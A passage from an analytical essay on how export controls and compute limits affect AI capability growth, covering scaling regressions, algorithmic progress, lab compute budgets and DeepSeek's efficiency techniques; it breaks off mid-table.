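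A lab that has to discover everything for itself will come closest to proportional slowing, as would the whole industry under a worldwide limit on compute, because no lab could run the missing experiments. A restricted lab that can read its rivals' papers, or hire people who have worked for them, is more likely to keep its old rate of algorithmic progress. The same regression could therefore predict the effects of a global limit much better than those of an export control.

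Re-estimating the regression after the restriction can make matters worse. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, capability rises by 1.79γ a year on compute growth of 0.69, so the new slope is 2.59γ, and an analyst might conclude that compute has become more powerful. In a comparison between a restricted lab and an unrestricted one, algorithmic progress that doesn't depend on chips instead narrows the capability gap, which makes compute look less powerful.

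Research also takes time to slow down. If λ is 1 and the growth of experiment compute suddenly halves, the second equation implies that algorithmic progress falls from threefold a year to about 2.1-fold after twelve months, and eventually to 1.7-fold. A restricted lab will therefore do better in the first year or two than the old regression predicts, even if its research depends entirely on compute. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this delay because they expect it to be short while compute is growing fast.

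Instead of lowering the growth rate of a lab's compute, a government might cut the compute once and let it grow at the old pace afterwards. Suppose it cuts compute to a quarter. If the lab depends on its own experiments, its algorithms end up a third as efficient as they would have been, its effective compute falls to a twelfth, and its capability lag settles at one year. If the lab gets its algorithms from elsewhere, only its training compute falls, and the lag stays at a little under seven months.

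### The test on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

Because compute and algorithms improved together, historical data can't separate γ from the rest of the slope. Whitfill and colleagues therefore studied two model families, Llama 3.1 from the American company Meta and Qwen 2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba. Models within each family share algorithms but differ in training compute. For Llama, they measured time horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They also inferred time horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

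They then fitted

log time horizon = constant + γ × log training compute

with a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark but a single γ for all 30 data points. The shared slope explained most of the variation that the constants left over, with an R² of 0.906 (an R² of 1 would mean a perfect fit).

The points level off somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same text, so the ratio of data to model size differs from model to model. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used a published formula for loss to calculate the least compute that could have achieved each model's loss. R² rose to 0.949 when they used this figure instead of actual compute.

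This is decent evidence for a stable γ over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The slopes were also fairly similar in the two families, which is encouraging because Alibaba developed Qwen 2.5 while the chip controls were in force and Meta faced no such limits. But there are only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the result decisive. A curve that lets γ decline as compute rises fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. A declining γ would both hinder and help a government trying to hold a rival back. A given ratio between two labs' compute would produce a smaller gap in capability, but a lab with slow compute growth would take longer to reach any particular level.

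The test also covers only the first equation. It shows how capability responds to compute when algorithms stay the same, but the outcomes in the worked example differ only because of the second equation.

### Assumptions under strain

Whitfill and colleagues accept that leaving out researchers is contestable. This omission rules out a runaway acceleration in which AI systems keep improving algorithms without more chips. In an appendix they add labour to the research equation, giving it about two-thirds of the weight, and assume that a lab's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's had. Halving compute growth then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The difference is small mainly because staff numbers rise slowly. If AI assistance made the effective research workforce grow fourfold a year, as fast as compute, their formula would give a slowdown of about a third.

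That possibility is no longer remote. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of a recent speed-up at the company to AI assistance. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) puts the share below half after accounting for growth in research compute.

The steady growth from which Whitfill and colleagues inferred a constant γ has not lasted either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. In separate work, Epoch AI dated a 90 per cent acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024 and a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in a 2026 update, after which its data showed the time horizon growing about tenfold a year, or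 doubling about every 3.6 months.

To produce that pace with the original parameters, research and training compute would have had to grow about fifteenfold a year instead of, say, fourfold. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, at least at Anthropic. Whitfill and colleagues had forecast that slower compute growth would delay models capable of month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. Both dates now look too late. The seven-month trend broke at American labs that faced no chip controls, so a change in the trend at a Chinese lab would not by itself show that the controls caused it.

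Another assumption is that labs keep a constant split between training and experiments, which is the sort of behaviour Lucas expected people to change. Consider a lab that uses a tenth of its compute for final training runs and sees its total compute double every year. It can quadruple its training compute each year for two years by raising the share for final runs to 40 per cent. To quadruple it again in the third year, it would have to cut the compute for experiments by a third. Anyone watching only the training compute of its released models would see no restriction for two years, although its research was already getting less compute than it needed.

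Multiplying A and C is also problematic because the efficiency factor A can depend on C. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help large training runs more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a new design saves about 10 per cent at 10^20 FLOP but gives a fourfold efficiency gain at 10^25. A lab short of compute therefore gets less from such an algorithm, even when it knows exactly how the algorithm works.

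Scale-dependent methods also inflate measured progress while compute is growing. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a lab trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and another with 3 × 10^25 the next. The first year's algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. But with only 10^25 FLOP, the new algorithms would match what the old ones achieved with 2.5 × 10^25, a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson guesses that the bias is small when labs measure progress every few months. It could be larger when comparing a compute-poor lab with a compute-rich one, because their training runs may differ tenfold in compute.

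### Four relationships, from most to least stable

People who say that compute predicts capability may mean any of several relationships. These relationships differ in what else changes with compute, so regulation can disturb some more than others.

| Relationship | What differs between the models | How regulation could disturb it | Should it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to compute within one model family | Compute | Labs may choose methods that scale differently | Largely |
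| Compute needed for a fixed capability | Algorithms and data | Scarcity may speed up or slow down research | It should keep falling, at an uncertain speed |
| Trend across models over time | Compute, algorithms and research effort | Algorithms may no longer keep pace with compute | Only if algorithms slow in proportion |
| Comparisons between labs | All of these, plus staff and the labs' own choices | Compute-poor labs economise, copy or under-report | Least of all |

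Within a model family, γ is close to a structural parameter. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) also finds a strong effect of compute, using much broader data than the Llama and Qwen test: 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. After controlling for the developer and the period, it finds that ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50 per cent to about 69. Regulation could still change γ indirectly, if scarcity led a lab to adopt methods that work well in small runs and gain little from larger ones.

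The compute needed for a fixed capability is inversely proportional to A, so it falls as algorithms improve. A government can slow this decline but can hardly reverse it, because researchers still know the methods they have found when chips become scarce. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the smallest training run that reached a low fixed score on MMLU-Pro shrank fiftyfold, from about 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP.

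Suppose a restricted lab has 10^25 FLOP for its next model, while the leader has just used 10^26 with the same algorithms. Without the restriction, the lab would reach the leader's present level in 11 months. With its compute growth cut to twofold a year, it needs 13 months if scarcity speeds up its research, 15 if its algorithms keep improving at the same rate, and 22 if their improvement slows in proportion to compute growth. The restriction therefore delays the lab by two to eleven months. A forecast that ignored algorithmic progress would put its arrival at that level more than three years away.

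The trend over time is less dependable, since it holds only if algorithms respond to the restriction in just the right way. Past success in explaining the trend does not show whether they will. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90 per cent of performance at the frontier to training compute, but they compare Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, between which compute rose nearly 5,000-fold in under two years. Frontier training compute has usually grown four- or fivefold a year, so compute would explain a smaller share over a more typical period.

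Anthropic's more recent experience is similar. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He credited better algorithms with much of the recent gain, but said compute is still an important foundation for research.

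Comparisons between labs are the most fragile. In the notation of the model, the gap between two labs is

difference in log Y = γ × (difference in log C + difference in log A)

and a regression on compute alone gets γ right only if A is unrelated to C across labs. The better researchers at rich labs probably make the slope too steep, and economising at compute-poor labs flattens it.

Even without regulation, models trained with similar amounts of compute vary widely in performance. Training compute explains only 32 per cent of the variation in performance across all the models that Mertens and colleagues studied, and 45 per cent among major developers. After controlling for compute and release period, they found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency within a single company were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Some of that spread comes from specialised models that a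 general test doesn't suit. Still, an analyst who compares one unusually efficient model with one unusually wasteful one can easily miss the effect of a tenfold difference in compute between two labs.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Until about 2024, most of the compute behind a language model went into pretraining, the main run in which it learns to predict text. Labs have since put much more into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers, and into inference, where it reasons at length before replying. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that rules built around pretraining would become less effective as capability came from other sources, and thought that pretraining might be reaching its limits. Those limits have not appeared. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the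 frontier*, shows that Anthropic's pretraining loss has fallen over time, as OpenAI's has, but points out that this loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning stage.

Returns to reinforcement learning also have a different shape. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits them with an S-shaped curve in place of a power law:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

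R is the score, R₀ the starting score, R_max the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B the steepness of the curve. With a start of 20 per cent, a ceiling of 80 and B equal to 1, a model at C_mid scores 50. Quadrupling the compute raises the score to 68, and quadrupling it again raises it only to about 76. More chips therefore help a lab in the steep middle of the curve much more than one near the top, at least until somebody finds a recipe with a higher ceiling.

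Such ceilings are easy to overinterpret. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared S-curves, which level off, with curves on which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the observed range well but diverged beyond it, and the curve that extrapolated better varied between training runs and benchmarks. A restricted lab that seems to have reached a plateau may just have lacked the compute to go further.

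A model family no longer has a single γ, because two models with the same architecture and pretraining recipe can still differ in how much reinforcement learning they received and how long they reason. The relationship between compute and capability should remain stable if the lab scales every stage in a fixed way, but then the measure of compute has to include pretraining, reinforcement learning and reasoning.

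Leaving out part of the training compute makes algorithmic progress look faster than it is. Mertens and colleagues calculate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of fragments of training text, a formula designed for pretraining. If a lab doubles its total training compute by adding reinforcement learning, this estimate may not change, and the resulting gain in capability looks like algorithmic progress. The accelerations that Epoch AI found coincided with the rise of reasoning models, so some of them may reflect compute that the usual estimates miss. The same omission distorts comparisons between labs when one relies more on reinforcement learning than the other.

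A model can reach the same capability with less training if it uses more compute at inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes this trade-off, which appeared early in games. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue searched more than a hundred million positions a second, whereas DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned in training which moves were promising, mastered the harder game of Go while examining far fewer. Language models can also trade in the other direction, using more inference to make up for less training. Their accuracy tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of inference compute, so each further gain of the same size multiplies the compute needed per answer.

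Suppose that ten times the training compute and ten times the inference compute each add 10 points to a model's score. A lab with a tenth of its rival's training compute can then match the rival by using ten times as much inference compute on every question. This is feasible on a benchmark of a few thousand questions. It is harder with millions of customers, because inference uses chips for as long as the model is in service, and a lab under export controls is short of chips for inference as well as training.

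## Does algorithmic progress itself depend on compute?

In the worked example, the restricted lab's delay ranged from two to eleven months, depending entirely on whether a lab with fewer chips also finds better algorithms more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress slows in full proportion to compute. On that assumption, the slower compute growth that OpenAI itself projects would add seven years to the wait for models that complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability.

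Researchers need compute to find a method and check that it works. If the method is one of the scale-dependent ones described earlier, they may also need compute to benefit from it. Such a method can take little compute to find and still be most valuable to whoever has the most chips. This is partly why people who have studied the question disagree about how export controls affect research.

### What it cost to find the methods now in use

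In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose developers had described their training in detail. Barnett identified the innovations by working back through the models' predecessors. For each one, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used in the experiments in the paper that introduced it, and the combined speed of the chips that ran them.

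Many of the totals are small. The experiments behind the transformer, the 2017 design on which nearly all current language models are based, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 at full speed could do that much computation in about eleven hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP, because they are faster ways to calculate the same result and can be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still required a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, which spreads the memory load of training across many chips, took the equivalent of about fifty H100s.

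Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. About half would have been possible if a regulator had limited each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half if the limit had been eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which probably already have enough hardware.

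That margin is shrinking. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the FLOP needed grew about 2.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar rose only 1.3-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, a Chinese company can rent about 760 H200s, which do arithmetic no faster than H100s, in one place without its supplier needing a licence. Restrictions that would hardly have affected algorithm research in 2020 could soon begin to matter.

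The estimates also leave out failed experiments, later work to confirm a method in larger models, and unpublished work at closed labs. Barnett points out that doubling the cap would barely change the count, since the requirements span many orders of magnitude. But if only one idea in twenty works, each success takes about twenty times the published compute, which would change the count considerably. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to use them sparingly, so the published figures may exceed what the work required. Barnett expects that under scarcity they would run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner and look for methods that suit smaller systems. The Lucas critique applies here because the data describe research habits formed when compute was abundant.

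### Methods whose gains grow with scale

Josephson (2025) reached a different conclusion about export controls in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an article for Epoch AI's newsletter. Josephson and four colleagues at the University of Chicago divided algorithmic innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help only with a lot of compute and may have no effect or even do harm in a small training run. The team measured each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss.

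The paper's main example of a compute-dependent innovation is the transformer, with a gain of 10 to 50 at large scale. Another example is multi-query attention, introduced in 2019. Its training gain is 1, meaning that it saves no training compute, but it does save memory. A transformer compares each new fragment of text with the earlier ones and has to store data about them all, and multi-query attention reduces the amount stored. This hardly mattered in the small models of 2019, but developers of much larger models, including PaLM and Falcon, later adopted it. Multi-query attention therefore depends on scale in a weaker sense than the transformer does. Its training gain doesn't grow with compute, but large models create the memory problem it solves, and a lab that had only trained small ones would have had little reason to invent it.

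The team added three compute-independent methods to a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a ninth of the full model's size, to see what was possible without scale. Together the methods gave a gain of about 3.5. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain in the historical record, and expects export controls to slow progress by making such innovations harder to discover and confirm. However, the team tested only one model size, so its experiments can't show that any gain grows with scale. That claim rests on a reading of the literature, in which nearly all the compute-dependent advances were the transformer and its derivatives.

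*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers of different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, with LSTMs, the older design that the transformer replaced, which reads text one fragment at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

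A gain grows in this way when the new design's loss falls more steeply with compute. Suppose that loss, above the floor that no amount of compute can remove, falls as C^(−a) with the old design and as C^(−b) with the new one. To match a new-design run of size C, the old design needs compute proportional to C^(b/a), so

compute-equivalent gain ∝ C^(b/a − 1)

If a and b are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If b is 25 per cent larger than a, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.8, so a gain of 8 at 10^17 FLOP becomes about 140 at 10^22 FLOP.

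Gundlach and colleagues estimate from their measured curves that algorithms became about 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023 for a training run at 2023's scale. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for balancing model size against training data, contributes 3.7, and the other innovations they include together contribute 2.6. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the gain in logarithmic terms. For a run of only 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same decade may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give.

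Scale-dependent gains of this size could considerably inflate the usual estimates of algorithmic progress. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of increasingly large models with the same design appears to gain 63 per cent a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary transformers. Some of the measured progress would therefore stop as soon as compute stopped growing, even if researchers remained equally productive.

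How much algorithmic progress would stop is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues' largest model was more than 10,000 times smaller than the largest Llama 3.1, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation. Better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap, although the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in slope is a quarter smaller or larger. The study does not test better data or reinforcement learning. The data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index can't settle the question either, because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the index's method, had too few suitable models across different scales to check whether algorithmic progress depends on scale.

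Together with Barnett's estimates, the results weaken Josephson's claim about discovery. The transformer accounts for most of the gain that grows with scale, yet its inventors needed only eight chips. It also beat the LSTM in the smallest comparisons, so researchers could see its promise without training a huge model. Chinchilla scaling supports Josephson's claim better. OpenAI's earlier rule, published in 2020, gave too little weight to training data, partly because the experiments behind it were too small. The two rules perform almost equally well at that scale, and researchers didn't correct the mistake until 2022. Other methods may look useless in small runs but work well in large ones, as Gundlach and colleagues warn. Nobody can tell how many there are, because nobody has tested them at scale.

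### How labs divide their compute

Labs' budgets show how much they value experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about a tenth went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released.

Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared these totals with the estimated cost of training the models each company released. To estimate each cost, they divided the model's training FLOP by the chips' actual speed, typically 15 to 35 per cent of the maximum in pretraining, and multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental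 price of $1.50 to $3 per hour. For example, a run of 10^24 FLOP on H800s at 25 per cent of full speed takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost roughly $2.5 million at $2.25 each.

| Lab | Period | Research compute spending | Share for final runs | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
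| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

Denain and Wu argue that a lab behind the frontier can learn from its rivals' work, skip some experiments and devote a larger share of its compute to final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is similar to OpenAI's. MiniMax's result also depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Excluding that training run lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 per cent, though this figure is too low because the spending total still includes the research behind Hailuo 02.

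With only three uncertain estimates, we can't separate the effect of being a follower from differences in products and business models. The shares also measure spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of computation than of spending. OpenAI spent about 24 times as much as Z.ai on everything except final runs, which could mean either that followers need far fewer experiments or that Z.ai could not afford more. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a similar split for OLMo 3, a family of open models, but that adds only a fourth case.

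The budgets do suggest that experiments matter, because otherwise OpenAI could have moved billions of dollars' worth of compute into bigger final runs. In Cunningham and colleagues' formal version of this argument, a lab that spends its research budget as efficiently as possible gives each input a share equal to the percentage by which research output would rise with 1 per cent more of that input. If the lab misjudges, the shares still reflect what it believes each input contributes. However, not all of the $4.5 billion went on the search for better algorithms, and the estimate is two years old. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure for all purposes at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Labs mostly keep secret how they divide such sums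 between experiments and final runs, though Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public reporting on how labs allocate their compute.

### Cheap ideas and automated researchers

People who expect algorithms to keep improving without more chips argue that small experiments are usually informative enough. Josephson reports Tom Davidson's objection that very few training runs are at the frontier of scale, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, which suggests that researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. Josephson replies that "small" at a leading lab now means dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is a fair reply about whether a handful of academics could keep up, but it is less persuasive about export controls. A sizeable Chinese lab can obtain a few hundred good chips, even if it can't run as many such experiments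 at once as its American rivals.

Gundlach and colleagues' own results give Davidson some support. They compared a modern transformer with a version without several improvements made since 2017, and the modern one's advantage stayed about the same at every size they tested. A lab could find improvements like these in small runs and expect them to work in large ones, although each saves less than half the compute.

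The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes large gains in small training runs. Nanochat, a recent training program, can train a model for $73 that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. The essay tentatively divides this 600-fold saving into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software to the hardware, and 8 from better data. Without the hardware factor, the gain is a hundredfold in seven years, or nearly a doubling every year, though for a model that is tiny by current standards. The breakdown is guesswork by a self-described non-expert. But if data is the largest factor, experiments that compare only architectures miss much of what a lab with little compute can do.

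AI systems that do research could also make up for a shortage of compute by supplying more labour. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With compute fixed, ten times the labour produces 3.5 times the progress. Four times the labour would slightly more than make up for losing three-quarters of the compute. But the formula assumes that labour can keep replacing compute however scarce compute becomes. If every idea needs a test run, extra researchers will eventually just wait for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite only one attempt to measure how easily labs can swap labour for experiment compute, and they describe it as inconclusive.

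Automated researchers also need chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) that AI-driven research used about 12 per cent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of that month. A lab with a fixed stock of chips can't use the ones running automated researchers for experiments.

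The returns may also run out quickly. In a test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement. The agents' result comes from a single run on a single task. Evidence from research inside the labs would be much better, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative in assessing the company.

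### A lab with frozen compute

The disagreement is clearest for a lab whose compute stops growing. Suppose that before this freeze, as in the earlier example, its compute grew fourfold a year and its algorithmic efficiency threefold. The table shows how much more efficient its algorithms become after the freeze under three assumptions. The middle row uses Tadepalli's formula and assumes that labour, including AI labour, grows fourfold a year both before and after the freeze.

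| What limits algorithmic progress | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute alone | 2.0x | 2.9x | 5.2x |
| Labour and experiment compute together | 2.4x | 5.0x | 33x |
| Neither; progress continues as before | 3x | 9x | 243x |

Scale-dependent methods could make the lab's position worse. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which

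capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If T is frozen at 10, improving A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. After that, better algorithms add nothing until the lab gets more compute, even if its rivals share their discoveries freely.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the past may be a poor guide here, because labs may have found methods that favour large runs as a result of planning large runs. A lab that knew its compute would stay fixed would have a reason to search for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do. This is another example of induced innovation, and it means that scale dependence could itself be a result of the years when compute was plentiful.

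With compute frozen, progress would accelerate only if AI improved research faster than good ideas became harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that this would happen if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive after a period in which the company's models gained 16 points, which works out at 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, but they expect the gain per point to be rising.

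These predictions take time to diverge. After one year, the top and bottom rows of the table differ by a factor of only 1.5, far less than the 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found among models from a single company. After five years, they differ by a factor of nearly 50. The chip controls are four years old, and they have never stopped a Chinese lab's compute from growing, because the labs could still buy weaker chips at home and rent better ones abroad. Any slowdown in their research would therefore be harder to detect.

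## Did chip scarcity make DeepSeek and other Chinese labs more efficient?

DeepSeek's technical reports suggest that a shortage of chips led to a few of its efficiency techniques, but the most important ones have other likely origins. DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese trading firm High-Flyer, publishes an unusual amount of detail about what its engineers worked on, though it is still hard to tell from outside whether a lab's research has slowed. In December 2024 it released V3, which performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek had trained V3 on the H800, the chip with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and many commentators concluded that scarcity had made the company efficient.

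### How V3 saves arithmetic, memory and traffic

V3 needs less arithmetic in large part because of a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters to process each fragment of text. V3 divides most of its parameters among many small networks, called experts. A typical layer has 256 experts from which a routing step picks eight for each fragment, plus one more that every fragment uses. V3 therefore has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each fragment. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, reports that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per fragment, compared with 394 billion for Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both of which use all their parameters every time.

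Multi-head latent attention, like multi-query attention, shrinks the data that a model in use has to store about earlier text, which can fill a chip's memory in a long conversation. V3 is trained to compress this data into a shorter list of numbers. It stores about 70 kilobytes per fragment of text, compared with 328 for Qwen and 516 for Llama. A text of 100,000 fragments therefore takes up about 7 gigabytes instead of 33 or 52, and an H800 has only 80.

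DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic in V3's training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. These take up half the space, and the H800 can in theory process them twice as fast, but they cause larger rounding errors. To limit these errors, DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an extreme value would distort only the others in its group, and regularly moved running totals to a part of the chip that keeps more digits. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) reports that 8-bit training changed the loss by less than 0.25 per cent in tests on two smaller models.

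The remaining changes deal with traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so the data for each fragment had to travel to the chips that held its experts and back. Without these changes, this traffic would have taken about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek reduced it by limiting each fragment to experts in at most four servers. The data crossed the slow network between servers once for each server, then moved between the chips inside that server over faster links. A scheduling method called DualPipe let the chips work on one batch of text while the data for another were in transit.

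DeepSeek also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, or 15 per cent, to manage the traffic. The chip's fastest arithmetic circuits sit idle in those units. DeepSeek asked chip makers to build separate hardware for the job.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

Training V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours, or about 57 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion fragments of text used 2.664 million hours, training on longer documents used 119,000, and the final stages used 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which puts the cost at $5.576 million. The run used between 3 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

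The report states that this figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, since it is a rental price for chips. V3 learned some of its reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 series of models, and 5,000 hours is far too little to have covered training those models too. If V3's final run used the same share of research compute as final runs did at Z.ai, about an eighth, the computing for the whole project would have cost about $45 million. The $5.6 million can fairly be compared with the cost of another lab's final run, but many readers compared it with American labs' entire budgets.

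### What changed in V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes the next major design. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them to process each fragment, and can handle a million fragments at once. At that length, most of the computing goes into looking back over earlier text. V4 reduces this work by merging the stored data for neighbouring fragments into single entries. Some layers merge only a few fragments at a time and read only the entries that seem most relevant, while others merge many more and read every entry.

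When a text is a million fragments long, V4-Pro uses 27 per cent as many operations for each new fragment as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10 per cent as much memory for stored text. The savings are smaller for short texts. V4 also stores its experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers, which saves memory but does not yet speed up the arithmetic, because current chips process them no faster than 8-bit ones.

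DeepSeek trained most of V4 with Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters that reaches a given loss in fewer steps than the previous standard. The American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024, and a team at Moonshot, another Chinese lab, adapted it to large models in 2025. Because methods pass between Chinese labs and between China and the United States, it is hard to credit the efficiency gain to any one country's circumstances.

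V4 no longer limits each fragment to four servers. Its software divides the experts into small groups and starts computing each group as soon as its data arrive, while the next group's data are still travelling. DeepSeek calculates that one gigabyte a second of link speed is then enough for about 6.1 trillion operations a second. A chip working at 600 trillion operations a second would therefore need roughly 100 gigabytes a second, well below the 2022 export rule's threshold of 600 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek tested the software on Nvidia and Huawei chips and found that it made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast.

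DeepSeek used more compute to train V4-Pro than V3, despite its efficiency gains. V4-Pro has about a third more active parameters and was trained on more than twice as much text, so its pretraining took roughly three times as much arithmetic.

### Which techniques fit the chip controls

If scarcity shaped DeepSeek's research, the clearest signs should be in techniques that compensate for the features the US government restricted. According to Zhao and colleagues, Nvidia cut the speed of the links inside an H800 server from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second to comply with the rules. Slower links make tensor parallelism inefficient, because this common method splits each matrix multiplication across several chips, which must exchange partial results at every layer. DeepSeek therefore avoided it when training V3. Each chip then had to hold more of the model, so the engineers looked for further ways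 to save memory.

An American lab training the same model on H100s would have had much the same reason to use the four-server limit, although Zhao and colleagues present it as a design for the H800. The limit reduces traffic on the network between servers, which carries about 50 gigabytes a second per chip, and standard H100 servers have network connections of the same speed. The links between chips inside a server are faster for the H100 than for the H800, so passing data on inside the server should work at least as well.

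The export controls are a poor explanation for latent attention. DeepSeek introduced it with V2 in May 2024, when the H800 had as much memory as the H100. The controls on memory chips that *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes came only that December. Export controls don't explain 8-bit training well either, because it gives the same speedup on the H100, which also has the limited precision that DeepSeek had to work around.

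| Technique | What it saves | Did the controls create the problem? | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
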